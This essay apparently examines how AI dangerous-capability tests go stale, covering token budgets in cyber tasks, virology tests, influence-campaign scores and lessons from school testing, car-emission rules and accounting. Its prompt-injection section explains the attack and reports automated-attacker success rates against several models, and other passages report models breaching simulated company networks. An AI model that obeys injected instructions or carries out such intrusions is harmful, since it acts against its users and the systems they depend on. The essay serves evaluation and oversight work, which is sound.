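The outside work done in 2026 looked little like an audit. METR, which did much of it for Anthropic's models, mostly measured what a model could do and reported how far it trusted the measurement. For example, it reported that it could not find an upper bound for Mythos 5. It did not give an opinion on whether Anthropic had followed its framework, which is the central question in an Illinois audit.

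METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report came closer, because it judged a developer's claim against the evidence. METR found the support for Anthropic's conclusion inadequate. But there was no agreed standard for how much evidence such a claim needs, so METR had to use its own. Another reviewer could have required less evidence and approved the same report, and neither reviewer would have broken any rule.

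Critics of AI auditing complain that nobody has settled what a rigorous audit of a frontier developer must include. The Illinois Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements, which don't help an auditor decide whether a virology test still works. ISAE 3000 would help an auditor organise the work and report it honestly, but someone who understands the subject has to apply its five characteristics of good criteria. The Act does require auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety.

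Legislators seem to have known that the auditing profession wasn't ready. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have delayed yearly third-party audits until 2030 to give the new industry time to grow. The final law dropped the requirement. *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, notes that the 2028 start in Illinois leaves roughly a year and a half to build the expertise that audits will need.

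Who does the audits could matter as much as the rules. METR has revised its own task suite as models outgrew it, which is evidence against the idea that outsiders cling to old tests. Its reputation depends on measuring well, so defending an outdated test would damage it. An accounting firm would probably be slower to give up a test that everyone recognises, because its clients and regulators value conclusions that hold up when challenged.

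There is also no formally accepted test yet, because no regulator or standards body has approved one under these laws. The first Illinois auditors will have no earlier reports to follow. If they accept a developer's list of tests without comment in 2028, later auditors will have a precedent, and the developer can cite that acceptance when asked why a test is still on the list.

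## What goes wrong when an outdated test stays in use?

If the Illinois auditors check only that a developer ran the tests it promised, a test could stay in use for years after it stopped measuring the danger. The harm depends on what people still use the score for. The most dangerous case is when a developer relies on a low score in deciding to release a model without stronger safeguards.

### A low score that hides ability

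Suppose a developer tests its models on 50 hacking exercises, with one attempt at each and a small computing budget. It decided some time ago that a model that solves 25 or more needs stronger safeguards. Its new model solves 20, so the developer releases it without them. A few weeks later, an outside team gives the same model ten attempts at each exercise and a larger budget, and it solves 35.

The model hasn't changed. It solves 14 of the exercises every time. It succeeds on another 20 in about three attempts out of ten, so one attempt at each adds about six solved exercises. It can't solve the other 16 on the small budget. With ten attempts, its chance of at least one success on each of those 20 is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, so it solves about 19 of them instead of six. The larger budget also lets it solve two of the 16 hard ones.

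The 70% may not be comparable with the 50% threshold, which the developer set for single attempts. If the developer chose 50% by giving human experts one try each, it should let the experts try again too. If it chose 50% by asking what a real attacker would need, it should test the model under an attacker's conditions. An attacker can usually try again, and in hacking can easily see which attempt worked. Either way, the 40% is no longer a reason to think the model is safe.

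The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular looked for this effect in their own private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, compares models released before November 2025 with models released that month. AISI let each attempt use up to 50 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both let the models compress their earlier work so they could keep going.

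The newer models gained more from the extra budget than the older ones did, and could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Until then, extra budget had rarely changed results much, because many models got stuck early. A low limit was therefore a sensible way to save money when testers chose it. The test had not changed, but the limit became a flaw because models got better at using long attempts.

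AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. It warned that a model scoring 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it over a capability threshold. The example is hypothetical, but it would require a gain of only about five percentage points per doubling.

A later post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a time horizon, defined as the length of task on which a model succeeds 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when its token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million. For the best models, it rose from roughly two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours.

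The post also explains that a fixed token limit distorts results most on the hardest tasks, because the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model succeeded with a limit below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, AISI would have recorded no completions, even for models that could do it.

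### How far the effect reaches

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether this holds outside hacking. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with five attempts per task under each of two conditions. Under one condition, the model was told after each answer whether it was right, and under the other, only that its answer had been saved. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over the six models.

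| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
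| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, so it amounts to between one and two extra problems per model. Scores on the two software benchmarks barely changed, but testers already run them with large token budgets. AISI's post reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The two results are consistent and suggest that the danger comes from old, small budgets that nobody has revisited.

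The gains from resubmitting need careful interpretation. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the model's answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback on whether an answer was right and 9.3 without it. A hacker gets that kind of feedback automatically, because the break-in either works or fails. Someone asking for advice on growing a virus may not learn for weeks that the advice was wrong, so the lower figure is probably the better guide in that case.

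METR found much less to worry about in its software tasks. People had asked whether its simple scaffolds were holding models back, so in February METR (2026) tried Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold, and GPT-5 seemed to do slightly worse with Codex, though neither difference was significant. METR then raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

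METR tested only two models, and both predate 2026. On Anthropic's kernel task, a different scaffold more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's speed-up. So a developer has to run the model again with more budget to find out whether better elicitation raises its score. This is cheap for hacking tasks. AISI's attempts at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,600.

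Testers often report the score at the point where extra budget stops helping. METR (2026) pointed out in July that this doesn't work if the score never levels off. McFadyen and colleagues compared ten models on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. Their scores at that budget are lower bounds on what the models can do, so they are poor evidence that a model is below a threshold.

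### A test that is too gentle

A test with a weak attacker gives the same false comfort. Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and its general-release version, Fable 5.1, has an example from prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email, so that the model acts against its user. The test measures how well a model resists attack rather than what harm it could do.

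Gray Swan, a security company, trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It later trained a stronger one for longer, on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic published both sets of results. The percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded when the models were using extended thinking and had no special defence against prompt injection:

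| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 under the older test, but it was the weakest of the four models under the new one. Part of this change comes from a filter that passes suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which handled most of Fable 5.1's traffic and was the target of all the successful attacks. Anthropic also regards the new test's stronger attacker as a stress test, since real attackers rarely get to practise on their exact target. Still, the older numbers would have badly misled a customer about Opus 5.

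Anthropic said it would use the stronger attacker as its main coding test from then on. Publishing the old and new results together was very useful because readers can see how reassuring the old results should have been.

### Models that look alike

A saturated test can also fail to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. AISI's suite of narrow hacking tasks became saturated in 2026. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the suite's longest tasks, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens.

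AISI knew that the limit understated what the models could do. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI kept the limit so that results would stay comparable, and said that without it the "success rates are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate". The limit therefore also kept the old tasks hard enough to be worth running. This is a reasonable way to preserve a trend, as long as nobody reads the capped score as the most a model can do.

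Short tasks can fail to reveal large differences between models, as METR's time-horizon curve shows. Suppose model A has a 50% horizon of 100 hours, model B has one of 400 hours, and the chance of success falls with task length at the same rate as in the earlier METR example (β = 0.6). On two-hour tasks, A succeeds 96.7% of the time and B 99.0%. Over 71 tasks, that is a difference of fewer than two successes, which could easily be luck. On 200-hour tasks, A succeeds 35% of the time and B 65%.

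Simulated networks are closer to those long tasks, because the model has to complete many steps in sequence without help. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 attempted two of them, and performance kept rising with the computing budget. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI reported that it did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best.

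The Last Ones represents a small and weakly defended company. AISI then built harder networks and published results on the hardest, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth.

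AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't describe what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network also had no security team watching it and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These conditions make the absolute result overstate the danger of a real attack, but they matter less for the comparison if they were the same for all three models.

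A developer that had kept only short tasks would have seen little of this, because models released months earlier were already close to the top. Irregular found a similar jump with harder tests of its own. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 59% of a set of full attack scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 27%. On a set that uses real software and hardware, the results depended on the level:

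| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The Elite challenges don't distinguish the two models either, since both failed all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the other three levels, which suggests that Irregular's difficulty labels don't match what was hard for that model. If Irregular had published results for only one level, readers could have concluded that GPT-6 Astra was twice as good, more than four times as good or no better, depending on the level.

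Zero Energy has the same weakness, because it clearly separates the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol but not from each other. One Astra model succeeded in all 12 attempts and the other in all 11. These results are compatible with true success rates as low as about 78% and 76%, so either model could be the more reliable. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". The test was saturated for these two models on the day AISI published it.

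Testers can record more than success, though. METR's July note describes fixing a score and comparing the resources each model uses to reach it. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. If a later model completes it for $5, the success rate will stay at 100%, but many more people will be able to afford the attack.

### Questions about viruses and work with viruses

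A test can measure the wrong thing even when models still score well below the maximum. On the written Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, more than two and a half times the expert average. Specialists who worked with the model thought it was less capable than that score suggests.

For the September card, Anthropic asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 3 means help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means rare insights like those a world-leading expert might provide. The biology experts' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. Two of the chemists rated it level with Mythos 5, and another gave it 0.

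Their comments explain some of the gap. The model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and gave yields and doses that turned out to be guesses. It also told users that practical obstacles would not be a problem, but readily changed its plan when challenged. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught the errors, and the others carried them forward. A written test with a marking key can't detect this, because it has no user who might believe a wrong answer. Whether users believe wrong answers may be the most important thing to measure for the known-weapons threshold, which concerns people with only basic training.

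Not all the evidence points towards less danger. In another exercise, five biologists with PhD-level training, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The two teams that included plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team without a plant-disease specialist beat one of those two teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

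Anthropic repeated the approach for Mythos 5.2 in November, with new scenarios. According to the results Mowshowitz quotes, the graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

These exercises come closer to the danger than multiple-choice questions do, but they end with a written plan. In the ones Anthropic describes, nobody had to grow cells, notice contamination or repeat a failed step. A laboratory trial would measure these skills directly by giving some novices a model and others only the internet, and counting how many in each group complete each procedure. The planning exercises can't predict the result of such a trial. Good plans might be useless to people with no laboratory experience, or the model might help them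 most with the everyday problems that a plan leaves out.

Experience in other fields shows the risk of guessing at a capability instead of testing it. METR wrote in January that models' time horizons on visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, because of problems such as poor perception. Although both kinds of task are done on a computer, a developer that had tested only software and assumed the same time horizon for visual tasks would have overestimated it by a factor of at least 40.

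Relying on the written test does little harm for known weapons, because the safeguards are already in place. The risk is greater for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 was below the novel-weapons threshold, but doubted that this way of testing would detect when someone works out how to get past the models' weaknesses.

### An alarm without consequences

When Mythos 5.1's influence-campaign scores fell in the range for Anthropic's Tier 2, the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared to be saturated. Tier 2 is the level above Tier 1, which covers a model that can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps such a campaign normally needs. It is unclear how much a high score on a test like that should change anyone's view of the model.

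Suppose that, before the test, there is a 20% chance that the model has reached Tier 2, and that 95% of models at Tier 2 score in the range. If 20% of models that have not reached Tier 2 also score in the range, such a score raises the chance to about 54% (0.19 / (0.19 + 0.16)). If 90% of them do, it raises the chance only to about 21% (0.19 / (0.19 + 0.72)). Nearly every strong model then scores in the range, and it is rational to ignore the result.

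The published scores don't look like the second case. Mythos 5.1 beat the three other Claude models by 2.5 to 11 points, so the test was still separating models, although a better model could not have scored much higher. Anthropic's other reason was that the campaign's targets were simulated, and this could produce the second case. If simulated people are much easier to fool than real ones, many models that fall short of Tier 2 would score in the range.

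Either way, the range no longer served as an alarm. Three weeks later, Anthropic ranked Opus 5.5 on this test in the summary of the model's card, without mentioning a tier.

Staff who see a threshold explained away may also take the next one less seriously, although this is a guess that the cards don't document. Mowshowitz made the related complaint that Anthropic doesn't say what higher number on the biology tests for Mythos 5.2 would have triggered the threshold. Without that number, outsiders can't easily tell whether a result was reassuring or whether the company would have found a reason to discount any result.

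### When the score is only for comparison

Developers can reasonably keep an old test if they report its score only to show a trend and say so. Nobody is then using the score to clear a model, so a wrong or saturated score can't get a model cleared by mistake and matters far less. Anthropic labels its AI research results "not used for the RSP determination", which gives a careful reader most of the information they need.

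Running such a test does take computing and staff time. The influence-campaign test takes 48 simulated campaigns per model, and the published medians come from only 16 of them. The computing is probably cheap for a company of Anthropic's size, but staff still have to maintain the test, read transcripts for refusals and cheating, and correct mistakes. Gray Swan, for example, had listed some earlier prompt-injection results as coming from Claude 5 models without extended thinking, then found that the models had been using it because a default setting had changed.

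Testers can at least avoid wasting runs. AISI has released a tool, optstop, which it says keeps an evaluation going where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough. The tool should stop soonest on a test that a model passes almost every time.

Outdated tests also make extra work for readers, which is harder to see. The September card runs to more than 200 pages, and readers have to work out how to treat each score kept for continuity. People who quote a score also tend to leave out its label. In METR's January note, a main author of its time-horizon paper reports often seeing people treat the horizon as the time that a model can work alone and overstate how precise it is. These misreadings continue even though METR explains both points.

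An outdated test can distort a trend even when its results are correctly labelled. Using its limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that time horizons in hacking were doubling every 4.7 months. When it looked at models from the past year with 50 million tokens, the trend was about 60% steeper. Applied to the earlier figure, that would mean a doubling time of about three months, although the two estimates cover different periods. Newer models make better use of large token budgets, so the old limit understates their abilities more than those of older models and makes progress look slower than it is. Even someone who used the capped results only to judge the speed of progress would have expected dangerous abilities to arrive later than they did.

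## What happened when other fields kept or changed an old test?

School testers, car regulators and accountants were deciding whether to keep or replace old measures long before AI developers were. Their records show the drawbacks of each choice.

### American reading scores

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils to find out whether reading, mathematics and other skills are improving. Its 1986 round changed several procedures at once. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists a new definition of which ages were eligible and a move from testing at three points in the school year to a single period in spring.

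The reading results then looked wrong. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, described an apparent large fall among 9- and 17-year-olds and a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. It is hard to think of anything in schools that would set back the youngest and oldest groups within two years but not the group between them. NAEP had not produced such an odd result in 18 years, and it held back the scores for at least four months, as Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*.

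The fullest investigation was Zwick, Beaton and colleagues' *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). According to Education Week (1990), the report concluded that there had been a small but real decline in reading at all three ages, followed by a recovery by 1988. The rest of the drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. The investigators still didn't fully understand the results, and NAEP officials again agreed not to report them. Zwick (1992) attributed the drop only "in part" to changes in the order and context of the questions.

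Changing a question's context can affect how many pupils get it right. For example, they are more likely to get it wrong if it comes late in the booklet, when they are tired or short of time. Suppose that moving questions into new booklets makes some easier and others harder, typically by 5 percentage points. Averaged over 50 questions, the error is about 0.7 points (5/√50). If reading scores really change by about one point in two years, the error is nearly as big as the change. Testing more pupils doesn't reduce this error, because they all get the same rearranged booklets. NAEP's *Context Effects*, part of its technical documentation, draws the lesson from 1986 that changes in context and time pressure can add too much random error for measuring small changes.

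The investigators' rule was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended counting new questions towards long-range trends only after NAEP had used them in two consecutive rounds.

NAEP had also lost some trust. In June 1988, a review panel wanted procedures that would make even surprising results believable (Education Week, 1988). If students' reading had really declined sharply in 1986, officials would have had just as much reason to blame the test.

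Taken literally, the rule would mean never changing the test. Zwick described the dilemma as how to measure change while keeping up with advances in the curriculum and in testing. NAEP now runs two assessments. The long-term one keeps its content and procedures largely fixed, and the main one changes as school subjects do. This split fits the dilemma, though the 1986 results may or may not have prompted it.

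The drawback is that people can get different answers depending on which series they use. Mother Jones' *Is Our Kids Learning, Revisited* describes two commentators who disagreed over whether reading had improved. One used long-term scores for younger pupils since the mid-1970s, which showed significant progress, and the other used main scores for eighth-graders since 2002. The scores also cover different ages and periods, so this doesn't show that the tests themselves disagree.

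### American fuel economy

American law ties the national fuel-economy standard for cars to a test that is more than fifty years old. Under the U.S. Code, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must measure cars with the procedures it used for model year 1975, "or procedures that give comparable results". City driving counts for 55% and highway driving for 45%. The law makes an exception for the window labels on new cars, so the EPA can use a newer method there. That method accounts for faster driving, air conditioning and cold weather.

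The old test was probably kept unchanged because a carmaker's average fuel economy has to reach a set number of miles per gallon. If the EPA made the test harder, it would in effect tighten the standard without changing that number.

The label figure for a typical petrol car is roughly a quarter lower than the figure that counts towards the standard. A car that counts as 40 miles per gallon might have a label of about 30. This doesn't harm buyers, because they see the label. Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, a reprinted press release from the research organisation International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), includes the view that American consumer figures give a very accurate picture of fuel use on the road. That view applies only to the labels, so it doesn't support the 1975 procedures.

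Keeping two numbers has had modest drawbacks. People can confuse them, and the standard sounds more demanding than it is. Carmakers can still design cars to do well on the 1975 driving cycles. The meaning of "comparable results" can also be disputed. OpenJurist's *49 U.S.C. § 32904* lists three court decisions that applied this part of the law, the latest in June 2025. The provision was still in force in November 2026.

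### European car emissions

The European Union (EU) used one laboratory test to give each new car an official figure for carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions. Governments used the figure for taxes and subsidies, buyers used it to compare cars, and from 2009 the EU used it for binding targets. The car ran on rollers and followed a set pattern of speeds called the New European Driving Cycle, which dates from the 1970s. Testing in a laboratory had the advantage of putting every car through the same procedure.

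Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, compared the official figures with fuel use on the road for about 1.3 million cars, using 15 sources in eight countries. The gap is the amount by which road emissions exceed the official figure, as a percentage of the official figure. Combined with later work, it runs like this:

| Year | Official test | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old cycle | 8% |
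| 2009 | Old cycle | 17% |
| 2017 | Old cycle | 39% |
| 2018 | Old cycle | about 38% |
| 2021 | New procedure | 18% |
| 2022 | New procedure | 18% |
| 2023 | New procedure | 19% |

The figures for 2009 and 2018 are ICCT estimates that the European Court of Auditors cites in *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024). The figures from 2021 leave out plug-in hybrids and come from fuel meters inside the cars, whose data Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) analysed in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*. Because the two sets of figures come from different methods, the fall from 38% to 18% isn't an exact measure of how much the new test helped. The Court of Auditors cites studies suggesting that the new test closed about half of the gap.

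In laboratory tests, average emissions fell by 30%, from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 119 in 2017. Adding each year's gap between laboratory and road emissions gives about 184 grams on the road in 2001 and 165 in 2017, a fall of only 10%. The targets didn't close the gap. The Court of Auditors found that laboratory emissions fell by 16% between 2009 and 2019, while road emissions fell by less than 7%.

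Studies reviewed by Tietge and colleagues attribute most of the growth in the gap to carmakers optimising their cars for the test and using its loopholes. For example, carmakers supplied the figures for each car's air and tyre resistance, and independent testers measured higher resistance. One study estimated that this difference explained more than a third of the gap, and another estimated that laboratory tolerances explained more than half. The gap tended to jump when a carmaker released a new generation of a model. An average driver paid about €400 a year more for fuel than the official figures implied.

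The gap levelled off after 2015. Tietge and colleagues suggest, among other reasons, that carmakers had met their 2015 targets early and were under little pressure until 2020, or that they had used up most of the loopholes.

The European Commission knew that the test needed replacing, and in 2007 it joined Japan in sponsoring a United Nations group to develop a new one. The "dieselgate" scandal of 2015 sped up approval of the new test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure. It became compulsory for new types of car in September 2017, and the EU first used it to judge CO₂ targets in 2021, so the replacement took 14 years.

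### How Europe carried its targets over

The new procedure gives higher figures, so the EU could not simply keep the old target of 95 grams per kilometre. Suarez, Komnos and colleagues (2023), in *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles*, explain how the EU converted it. From 2017 to 2020, carmakers recorded both an old and a new figure for newly registered cars. They could get the old figure from a computer simulation, which saved them from physically testing every car twice. The EU then gave each carmaker a new reference target:

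new target = W × T / N

A carmaker's new target is W × T/N, where W is its 2020 average under the new procedure, N is its average under the old one, and T is its old target. If a carmaker averaged 100 grams under the old test against a target of 95, and 120 under the new one, its new target would be 120 × 95/100 = 114. It would be about 5% over its target under either test. A single conversion rate for the whole industry would have favoured carmakers whose figures rose least.

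The formula also gave carmakers a reason to report high figures in 2020. Under the new procedure, they can declare more than they measured but never less. If this carmaker had declared 126 grams when it had measured 120, its target would have been 119.7. It could then have almost met the target in later years by declaring the 120 it had measured.

The EU nevertheless used declared figures for 2021 to 2024, which gave a fleet-wide target of 115.1 grams. To protect against this kind of inflation, it used measured figures for later targets, which gave a starting point of 110.1 grams. A 15% cut from that gives the 2025 target of 93.6 grams, while the same cut from 115.1 would have given 97.8.

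The new test's official figures are also becoming less accurate. The gap between official and real emissions has grown only slightly for ordinary cars, but for plug-in hybrids it rose from 265% in 2021 to 401% in 2023, mainly because the test assumes that people drive on electricity more than they do. For plug-in hybrids registered in 2024, real emissions were six times the official figure, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*, and carmakers want the EU to cancel a correction due in 2027.

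This time the EU prepared for official figures to drift away from real fuel use. New cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, and the European Environment Agency says the Commission must use the data to check that official figures stay representative. By the end of 2026 the Commission must also assess a way of adjusting carmakers' figures from 2030 if the gap grows. Díaz and colleagues think the data would allow such adjustments as early as 2027.

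### Changing an accounting method

Suppose a company reports profits of 100 one year and 110 the next, and a better accounting method would give 95 and 115. Profit grew by 10% under the old method and by 21% under the new one. If the company switches in the second year without recalculating the first, it will report growth of 15%, from 100 to 115, which is wrong under both methods. METR's time horizons had the same problem when the task suite changed.

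The International Accounting Standards Board's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* contains the main international rules on changing accounting policies. A company may change a policy only if another standard requires it or if the new policy gives reliable and more relevant information, not merely to cut costs or make its profits look better. The company must then recalculate the earlier years it presents as if it had always used the new policy. It must also explain the change, give its reasons and show the effect on each line of the accounts.

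If the company makes every reasonable effort and still can't recalculate some earlier year, it applies the new policy from the earliest year it can and explains why. The IASB lets it switch to a better policy even if it can't recalculate any earlier year.

Not every change counts as a new policy. The standard has three categories, and each has a rough equivalent in AI testing:

| Kind of change | What the company does about earlier years | Equivalent in AI testing |
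|---|---|---|
| New accounting policy | Recalculates them and gives reasons | Replacing a test, or redefining a level of concern |
| New estimate, such as how long a machine will last | Leaves them alone | Revising a guess about how long a task takes people |
| Correction of an error | Corrects them and describes the error | Repairing a grader that marked right answers wrong |

Anthropic's redefinition of "high concern" on its DNA screening test looks like a new policy. Similar rules would have required the company to explain the change in its September system card and recalculate Claude Sonnet 5's result from June. METR came much closer to meeting such rules when it revised its tasks in January 2026, because it reran some of the older models and gave reasons for leaving out the others.

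The IASB also lets a company treat a change as one of estimate, and leave earlier years' figures as they are, when it can't easily tell whether it is changing a policy or an estimate. A rule for AI tests would need to be stricter, because almost any change to a threshold can be described as a better estimate.

Its ban on hindsight doesn't transfer well either. A company correcting an old estimate of what it owed staff for sick leave must ignore a bad influenza season that came later. Similarly, someone judging whether a developer acted reasonably in 2024 should consider the elicitation methods available then. But someone who wants to know how dangerous that model is, perhaps because people still use it, should test it with today's best methods. A corrected record should include both scores, each with the date of the methods used.

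### What the cases have in common

The American arrangements work because they use separate measures for separate purposes. Regulators hold carmakers to the 1975 procedures, while buyers read the newer label. NAEP uses one test to follow reading over decades and another to follow what schools now teach. In the EU, regulators, tax offices and buyers all relied on a single figure, so all of them were misled as it became less accurate. AI developers can follow the American approach by keeping an old test to track trends, running a newer one to inform decisions, and labelling both clearly.

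A fixed test also seems to hold up better when nobody gains from the result. NAEP's trouble in 1986 came from its own changes in procedure. Europe's test barely changed, but carmakers had targets to meet, and the gap more than doubled between 2009 and 2017. ICCT (2017) found that the gap also grew in the United States, China and Japan between 2001 and 2014, but it grew fastest in Europe. These markets differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of targets.

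Dangerous-capability evaluations are closer to the European case, because a developer gains from a low score. Like the carmakers, it can get one without breaking the test's rules, in this case by putting little effort into elicitation.

The safe way to change a test is usually to run the old and new versions on the same subjects. The Spanish website km77.com measures fuel use by driving cars on a fixed route of about 500 km. In 2016 it lowered its top speeds to match Spanish speed limits, and it tested some cars at both the old and new speeds. Tietge and colleagues report that among 2017 models, the average gap between measured and official fuel use was 48% under the old method and 24% under the new one, a difference of 24 points. But for the 20 cars from 2016 and 2017 that were tested both ways, the difference was only 18 points. The other 6 points probably reflect differences between the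 two groups of cars.

The European worry about inflated figures also applies to AI. Suppose a developer sets the threshold on a new test at 20 points above the score of an older model it considers safe. A higher score for the older model raises the threshold, so the developer would have a reason to elicit the old model well and the new one badly. An outsider could check for this by asking that both models get the same tools, attempts and budget.

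### Where the cases fail as guides

Europe's gap took 16 years to grow from 8% to 39%, and replacing the test took 14 years. NAEP's advice to use new questions in two consecutive rounds meant waiting at least two years, because its rounds in the 1980s were two years apart. According to Sarma and colleagues, a leading AI benchmark saturates in about two years, so a developer that followed NAEP's advice could approve a new test just as it stopped being useful.

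Drift is also easier to repair than saturation. Even with a gap of 39%, the old European test still separated cars that used more fuel from cars that used less, and analysts could correct an average by adding the gap back. A saturated test no longer shows such differences. The EU's formula wouldn't help, because it works only if the old result still shows how far each carmaker is from its target.

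The most serious difference is that researchers could measure how much fuel cars really used. They used fuel receipts, test drives and eventually meters in millions of cars to prove that the official test was failing. Nobody can collect similar data on whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Even a few real attacks would be unacceptable, and an absence of attacks might mean only that nobody had tried. Uplift trials and expert red teaming are the nearest substitute, but they are tests too and can go out of date. Real-world evidence may be easier to get in hacking, where attacks are common and some leave traces.

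AI developers have one advantage over NAEP: if they have kept their old models, they can run them on a new test at any time. The nine-year-olds NAEP tested in 1984 were no longer nine when the 1986 booklets came out. Accounting rules sometimes let a company argue that redoing earlier years is impracticable. A developer that has kept its old models would find it hard to argue this, but outside testers still could for models that a developer has withdrawn.

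## How can old and new scores be put on one scale?

The most direct way to link old and new scores is to run old models on the new test, but a developer may have changed its tests several times since it last did this. Other methods require the old and new tests to have something in common, such as models, tasks or the ability they measure.

Besides keeping a trend going, linking shows where an old capability threshold falls on a new test, which matters more for decisions about safeguards.

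### Running both versions on the same models

Anthropic's update of the Virology Capabilities Test is a simple case, because the company published scores on both versions for two models:

| Model | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 | −0.04 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 | +0.03 |

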